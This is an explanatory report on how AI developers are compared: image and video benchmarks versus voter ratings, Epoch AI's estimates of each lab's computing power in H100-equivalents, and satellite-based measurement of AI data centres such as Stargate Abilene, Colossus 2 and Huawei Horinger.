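GenEval scores and voters' ratings on Artificial Analysis differ most sharply for Janus Pro, an image model from the frontier developer DeepSeek. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that Janus Pro scored 80% on GenEval, compared with 67% for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On Artificial Analysis, Janus Pro has 532 points and DALL-E 3 has 776, so voters would prefer DALL-E 3's image about 80% of the time.

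The GenEval score and the voters' preferences can both be right, because GenEval measured one important skill while voters judged the whole picture. Janus Pro's images are only 384 pixels across, which is enough for a program to count two clocks, but people notice blurred faces and missing detail. Treating the GenEval score as a general measure of image quality would have put DeepSeek ahead of OpenAI.

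Physics-IQ shows the opposite failure, in which a clip looks good but gets the physics wrong. A voter who compares two clips for ten seconds may choose the more beautiful one without noticing that its water flows the wrong way. Such errors hardly matter in an advertisement, but they matter more than beauty to a developer that hopes to train robots in generated worlds, so votes are the wrong measure for that purpose.

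Some newer automatic tests try to predict the votes. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced AutoEvals, which rank models using other models trained on millions of users' choices. This is faster and cheaper than collecting new votes, but the predictions will reflect the voters' tastes and blind spots, and they may be wrong about images unlike those in the training data, as GenEval's checker was.

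### Price, length, resolution and chosen examples

A rating applies to a model at particular settings. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its maximum setting, which costs 21 cents an image. On Arena, the median cost of a Sunburst image was 4 cents. OpenAI leads on both sites, so its position doesn't depend on the expensive setting, but smaller differences between models might. Meta's Muse Image costs 1 cent an image on Artificial Analysis and is 83 points behind Sunburst, which means it still wins 38% of votes against Sunburst.

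Prices differ just as much for video. Among the models that tied on Artificial Analysis, FLUX 3 Max cost $2.55 a minute and Seedance 2.5 cost $34.12.

Standard settings can also hide a model's main advantage. Artificial Analysis asks for ten-second clips and reduces higher-resolution video to 1080p. Kling 4.0 can make 30-second clips in 4K, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. That test measures neither ability, though a film studio might care about both. Longer clips are also harder to generate well because a character's face has more time to change, so a ranking based on ten-second clips may not hold for 30-second ones.

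The size of a video model's lead can depend on whether the comparison includes sound. In June 2026, Alibaba's HappyHorse and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 were tied at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Without sound, HappyHorse led by 84 points, which corresponds to winning 62% of votes between the two. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that Seedance was narrowly ahead in Arena's preliminary results.

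Artificial Analysis does not lower a model's rating for refusals. If a model declines prompts that involve real people or copyrighted characters, Artificial Analysis rates it only on the prompts it completed and adds a note to explain this. That is reasonable for measuring quality, but a customer whose work needs those prompts will get less from the model than its rating suggests. *FrontierCS 2* instead counted refusals as failures.

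Votes also don't reflect how many attempts it takes to get a usable clip. DoNews' testers spent about 100 yuan ($14) on a handful of clips and list the usual faults: faces that change between shots, unconvincing noodles and shop signs in garbled Chinese. If a share *q* of clips are usable, the average cost of a usable one is the price per clip divided by *q*. On Arena, a Seedance 2.5 video costs $2.31 and a Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash video costs $0.70, so Seedance would have to produce usable clips more than three times as often to be cheaper per usable clip.

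Developers' own demonstrations leave out the failures. If a model produces a convincing clip in 10% of attempts, a developer that makes 20 clips has an 88% chance of getting at least one to show. A viewer can't tell that clip from one made by a model that succeeds every time.

Developers' formal comparisons are better evidence, but their results still depend on the choice of prompts and raters. Google's raters put Gemini Omni Flash first for video editing across 504 examples, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. Arena's voters put it second, 30 points behind Seedance 2.0. Google's raters also found it tied with Grok Imagine Video and Kling at animating 355 pictures from VBench.

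## How much computing power each developer uses

Unlike benchmark scores and votes, computing power also reflects a developer's unreleased work. But no developer publishes a full count of its chips, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. By these estimates, OpenAI had the most computing power at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e), and SpaceXAI was fifth, with just over a third as many. Some of the estimates are based on company disclosures, while others are close to guesswork.

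### Owning chips and using them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the same six months at $8.9 billion.

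Google and Meta own far more computing power than their AI divisions use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Google says around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. The other half runs advertising, search and translation as well as Google DeepMind's research. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total and used much of it to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

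In May 2026, SpaceX also agreed to rent out a data centre, leasing the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. In its list of the largest data centres, Epoch AI now names SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a chip as used by a developer if it is running and available to that developer for research, training or serving customers. A chip that sits idle for part of the day still counts in full.

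### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The formula for a whole fleet is:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so each one counts as 0.66 H100e, and 700,000 count as about 460,000 H100e.

The formula ignores memory, the network between chips and how much of the peak speed a developer achieves in practice. If one developer gets 40% of peak speed from its chips and another gets 30%, the first does a third more work with the same H100e. Memory matters especially for serving customers, because a chip producing an answer often has to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A developer with newer chips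 may therefore have a larger advantage than the H100e figures suggest.

Developers are more likely to disclose their electricity use than their chips. Converting one into the other requires knowing which chips they have, because newer ones do much more per megawatt. The power figures below are for computing equipment only:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Power per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
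| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 watts | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | 1,210 |

One gigawatt could therefore mean 690,000 H100e or 1.2 million.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate which chips used that power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so each year's extra power went to chips Nvidia had sold six weeks to six months earlier, to allow time for installation. For example, if H100s accounted for 60% of the power needs of the chips Nvidia sold in one year and older A100s for 40%, and OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

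The calculation for the end of 2025 starts with 1,900 megawatts. Two small corrections, one for what the figure covers and one for its accuracy, raise it to about 1,950 megawatts. The chip mix averages about 890 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of about 1.74 million H100e.

The chip mix greatly affects how much computing power OpenAI gained in 2025, when it added 1,300 megawatts while Nvidia was moving to a new generation of chips. The new capacity would have added 0.9 million H100e if it had all been H100s, or 1.6 million if it had all been GB200s.

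It is also uncertain whether the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it didn't, but if it did, OpenAI may have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Overhead can be large. For example, a planned campus in Louisiana will draw 330 megawatts to supply 245 megawatts of usable computing (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*).

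Spending offers a separate check on the size of a developer's fleet, which equals its yearly rate of spending divided by the cost of renting one H100e for a year (the hourly price times 8,760 hours). For example, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At an estimated $1.95 an hour, one H100e cost about $17,100 a year, so Anthropic had about 210,000. The difficult step is finding the rate at the end of the year, because a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January.

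OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. This method converts that to 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, however, the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e, about a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000. The close match for 2025 is reassuring but probably partly luck.

### Anthropic: a figure from its rival

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1.377 gigawatts.

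Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, so Nvidia's sales mix doesn't fit its fleet. Epoch assumes that Trainium2 drew about 52% of the power, at roughly 760 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest averaged 977. The blended figure is 865:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt = 1.19 million H100e

Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%. The 1.4 gigawatt figure matters much more, and it came from OpenAI, which had a reason to choose a low figure for its rival. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was presenting its computing capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic did not dispute that it was behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted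 by taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*).

Yet the spending reports suggest that the memo's figure is too high. Anthropic had about 75% as much power capacity as OpenAI but spent only about 42% as much in 2025, $6.8 billion against $16.3 billion. If both capacity estimates are right, OpenAI spent about $9,400 for each H100e it had at the end of the year, and Anthropic spent about $5,700.

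Part of the difference may come from cheaper chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, although a cloud company need not pass on the whole saving. Timing may explain some of the rest. Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, overtook Colossus 1 as the world's largest AI data centre only in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100e. It had about 470,000 by December, so Anthropic paid for many of the site's chips for half a year or less. But OpenAI's fleet was also growing quickly, so timing explains part of the difference only if Anthropic's growth came later in the year than OpenAI's. The two companies may also have counted different things.

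The Indiana site is a good reason to trust the power figure more than the spending ratio. If Anthropic had 42% as much computing power as OpenAI, it would have had about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Indiana and a second Amazon site in Mississippi provided 500,000 to 700,000. That would leave 30,000 to 230,000 H100e for all the TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon, which seems too few.

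### Google DeepMind and Meta: dividing up a parent's chips

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with everything Google owns and takes away what the division doesn't use:

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 operating × 0.46 allocated to DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

The number of chips owned comes mainly from estimates of chip sales. The 0.69 figure accounts for chips that Google had bought but not yet installed. When a fleet is growing this fast, even a few months' delay in installation leaves a large share of its chips out of use.

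The 0.46 for DeepMind's share of Google's compute is the weakest number, because Google has disclosed roughly how its compute divides between cloud and everything else, but not DeepMind's share of either. Epoch attributes 35% of the cloud half to DeepMind, mainly for running Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%.

Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on an accounting category that consists mostly of shared AI research, compared with the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays less for computing because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI takes this as weak, indirect evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and other uses, because it would leave only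 10% of the total for the Gemini app, advertising, search and everything else outside the cloud business. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of the total at between 32% and 67%.

The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs has the same problem. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 74% was operating, and Epoch AI guesses that 52% of the operating capacity went to the AI division. Adding a small amount of rented capacity brings the total to just under 1 million H100e. The evidence for the 52% includes offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch calls the estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's investment would go to its core business, but that investment covered much more than AI chips.

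SpaceXAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate, because its parent has described Colossus 1 and 2 in detail. At the end of 2025, the two sites had at least 340,000 Nvidia chips, equal to about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity, and assigns a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next stage was already running.

### Which developers were ahead

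Epoch AI's model draws thousands of plausible values for the uncertain inputs and repeats the calculation with each set. These are the estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (millions of H100e) | 90% interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | what the 1.9 gigawatts covers, and the chip mix |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | its share of Google's chips |
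| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | when Colossus 2 expanded |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The difference doesn't change the order.

SpaceXAI's interval lies entirely below those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it almost certainly had less computing power than each of them. All other pairs of intervals overlap, but some orders are still more likely than others. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent gives OpenAI about a 60% chance of having had more computing power than Google DeepMind, about a 90% chance of having had more than Anthropic, and about a 95% chance of having had more than Meta. It gives Anthropic about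 a two-in-three chance of having had more than Meta.

Epoch AI is more confident than this about OpenAI and Anthropic, describing Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025". One reason is that OpenAI raised about 50% more money that year. Another is that the two estimates share some sources of error, such as the power figures both use for Nvidia's servers. Epoch AI explains in its work on chip ownership that two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly clear, because a mistake in a shared input would move both estimates in the same direction.

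The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated in May that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips took three months to install. By that estimate, the five developers used about 38% of the total, and OpenAI alone used about 11%. If installation took six months, about 12 million were operating, and the five developers' share was closer to half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, cloud services and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

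### Models that run on a partner's computers

It is debatable whether the developers' totals should include the chips that cloud partners use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These chips run the developer's models, but the developer may not be able to switch them to research.

Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts in deciding what to count. Anthropic pays for this capacity, so Epoch's estimate for Anthropic includes it. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's capacity, so Epoch's estimate for OpenAI probably leaves it out, and the two totals are not quite comparable.

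Partners probably used little computing power to run Anthropic's models in 2025. They brought in roughly 20 to 25% of its revenue from running models, and most of its compute went to research and training, so partner-hosted services used about 10% of its total. Microsoft's use could add as much as about 25% to OpenAI's total, although Epoch AI's May analysis gave 50% as an upper bound. Adding 25% would raise OpenAI's total to 2.2 million H100e and reduce Anthropic's from 68% of OpenAI's to 55%. It would also give OpenAI a clearer lead over Google DeepMind, whose estimate already includes the chips that run Gemini for cloud customers.

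### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute has been catching up with OpenAI's. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and nearly $10 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, it will have spent about $29 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion. Anthropic's spending would then have risen from 42% of OpenAI's to 58% in a year. This is in line with Epoch AI's finding in November that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

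Spending is a worse guide to capacity than it was in 2025, because prices have risen. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links Anthropic's third-quarter loss to capacity that it also bought at short notice, which made up about half of its compute bill. Converting that bill into chips at 2025 prices would probably greatly overestimate Anthropic's capacity.

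Power forecasts avoid this problem but depend on construction schedules. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Parekh cites a similar projection of 5 gigawatts for Anthropic from the construction newsletter Measured AI. Five gigawatts would support 4.3 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, or about 5.5 million if all the additional chips were as efficient as the GB200. Both figures assume that the 5 gigawatts excludes cooling and other overhead. If these forecasts are right, the two companies are now much closer in capacity than they were a year ago, and may be level.

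Estimating how many chips OpenAI has from its power capacity will also be harder. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years. That is almost a quarter of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales mix doesn't include AMD chips.

How much computing power SpaceXAI can use depends on how much its parent, SpaceX, rents out. By the middle of 2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e. Excluding Colossus 1, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, and Google's contract takes about 280,000 of those. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX is still adding chips, but SpaceXAI could gain little from them if SpaceX rents most of them out.

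Google's supply is growing even faster. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier. But Google rents many TPUs to others, and Anthropic has begun buying them outright, so the shipments don't show how many reached Google DeepMind.

The largest numbers in the news are for future computing capacity. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus, and Rijo reported $895.4 billion from the amended version a week later. OpenAI's planned spending rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Some of Anthropic's contracts run for 20 years, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. These totals show how much each company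 intends to grow, but not which one has more chips today.

### Chinese developers

Nobody has published comparable estimates for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Epoch AI's ownership data group all companies based in China together. The data include Huawei's Ascend chips and the less powerful chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to meet American export rules, such as the H20, but exclude smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which an ownership count would attribute to the foreign cloud company.

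Even a perfect total for China would not show how much computing power each developer uses. Like the US total, it would include chips used for recommendations, cloud customers and other work, and China has no equivalent of OpenAI's power disclosures to help divide it up.

Spending figures exist for a few companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, where Epoch AI found enough data to separate compute from other costs. Converting that spending into H100e would require knowing which chips they rent and at what price. Revenue gives a rough idea of what Chinese developers can afford. In October, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A start-up such as Moonshot AI is therefore unlikely to match the American companies' spending from its own sales, but Alibaba can also use profits from its other businesses to pay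 for chips.

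## Measuring data centres from outside

Estimates of a developer's total computing power depend heavily on figures that companies choose to release. A single large data centre is easier to check because its cooling equipment, generators and power connections are outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had combined satellite photographs with permits and company statements to estimate the power and computing capacity of 99 AI data centres. The power estimates are usually good, but which chips a building holds and who uses them are much harder to determine from outside.

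### Finding a site and reading the images

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. These sources often give only a vague location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because Amazon had put up similar ones in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio.

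Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres wide, are sharp enough to show roughly when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels about 30 centimetres wide, which usually means buying images. These cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

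A data hall looks much like a warehouse from above, so analysts identify it by the equipment on and around it. Cooling units, on the roof or along the walls, are boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are rectangular units in rows, without fans. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid is usually a grey lot full of transformers and cables, but in China it is often inside a building. A building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

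Permits provide some details that the images don't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, and the generators' combined capacity is then a fair estimate of the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have far less backup than they would need to run at full power. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and some local governments don't publish permits online.

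Images can also show whether a company has kept to its permit. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, SpaceXAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

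IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. **Peak power usage effectiveness** (peak PUE) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would need 120 or 140 MW in total.

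Companies usually publish ordinary PUE, which compares the energy used over a period rather than the capacity. It tends to be a little lower than the capacity-based figure, because cooling systems work hardest on a few hot days. Google's data centres had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the cooling calculation at its best. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

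144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, so the match with the permit confirms the building's cooling capacity, but not its IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists less than half that, 79 MW per building. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that run hotter, which could explain the difference.

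### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can calculate IT power without the cooling model:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead, 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. This method is more reliable, but the chip count is rarely public. More often the calculation has to run the other way:

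Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is the power of a whole server, including its ordinary processors, memory and networking, divided by the power of its AI chips alone. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74, and each chip uses about 1,200 watts. Each building at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas, has 103 MW of IT power, which is therefore enough for about 49,300 chips. The site's builder, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 chips per building, equal to about 127,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip.

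When the type of chip is unknown, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The choice matters a great deal. All the buildings at Google Omaha have an estimated 79 MW of IT power, but their computing power differs enormously:

| Google Omaha | Operating from | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| Building 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
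| Building 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still valuable for following construction and broadly estimating capacity. Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip, which analysts infer from sales data and company statements, not images. This inference risks being circular, because some estimates of who owns which chips come from studying the owners' data centres. Epoch says it excludes those estimates when it infers the chips at a site.

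### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The eight buildings at Abilene hold chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power, some direct reports and others based on the cooling or the chips. Their estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch compared the sources and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than taking an average. With 103 MW of IT power, that implies a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

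In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six buildings totalling 618 MW were ready for the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building, the same figure Crusoe had already reported, so Oracle was probably repeating the design capacity rather than giving a new measurement.

It was harder to tell when each building started operating. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. The other two had looked finished in March, though fewer cars were parked beside them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates their opening to late May.

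The same page lists the whole site at 824 MW of IT power from 1 November, but the date for the last two buildings is a guess based on their appearance. Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch allowed another seven months for Building 8. By Epoch's own revised date, Building 3 had taken eight months from that stage, so late November would have been a better guess for Building 8.

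### Errors, hidden equipment and secret tenants

Epoch AI reports that about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW. Where another reference value exists, the cooling model's results range from 77% to 118% of it. Epoch tuned the model partly on those same sites, so it may do worse on new ones. Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice.

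Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Cooling towers evaporate water, so they remove far more heat than dry equipment with similar fans. The mistake is understandable, since Tom's Hardware reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 metres) across. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the operating site at 369 megawatts (MW).

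Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so estimates have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts. Epoch expects such buildings to become rarer as chips produce more heat in less space.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not reveal which developer uses it. Cloud companies often keep their tenants secret or don't disclose how tenants divide a site. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 473 MW of IT power in November, according to Epoch AI, which listed no user for the site in its June data. Epoch labels Google DeepMind's use of the chips at Google Omaha "speculative". Adding up sites is therefore a poor way to calculate a developer's total capacity unless its contracts are known.

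The list of sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the share at about 15% when the database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Much of the missing capacity may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and are harder to spot. The database is also less complete outside the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

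### Announced, under construction and operating

News reports often give one number for a data centre without explaining whether the capacity exists or has only been announced. For example, on 17 January 2026, Elon Musk called Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April, in a post quoted by 3DTested. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the IT power running that month at 239 MW and forecasts that the site will reach 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months later than Musk promised.

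Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that it will have 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028, but Epoch AI forecast in June that none of it would be running before then. Hyperion could matter a great deal to Meta's future models, but it contributed nothing to the models Meta released in 2026.

The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 MW of capacity operating in November, out of 1,925 MW planned for 2028. Even operating capacity overstates power use, because the data centres that Epoch AI covers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, due to idle time and maintenance.

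Plans can change even after construction starts. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. Anyone using the old announcement would credit OpenAI with capacity that now belongs to Microsoft.

Companies can also sound too optimistic about work in progress. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

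Outside forecasters have also been too optimistic. When it opened its database, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. In early April, Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power, or roughly 700 MW in total. In September, Abilene had six of the seven buildings it needs to pass 1 GW. Such delays matter for rankings because the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it grows by about a third in three months, nearly as much as a typical error in the power estimate.

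A data centre's planned capacity can appear to change when one source reports IT power and another reports total facility power. At OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total facility power for the Wisconsin site by late 2027, whereas the November 2026 ranking gives 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. Multiplying the newer figure by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives a facility total of 2.7 to 3.2 GW, so the planned capacity has fallen by much less than the difference between the two published figures. The completion date has slipped by some months.

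### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Satellite images are more important for studying data centres in China, which publishes less about them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI sites. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

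They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also lowers its capacity figure for each building because only about 76% of the racks in the district are reportedly in use. That leaves 170 MW for AI chips in operation.

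| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Main chips | about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C | about 440,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of the electrical power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing power, because Huawei's chips do less than half as much work per megawatt. China's plentiful electricity can offset some of this inefficiency, but only if Huawei can make enough chips.

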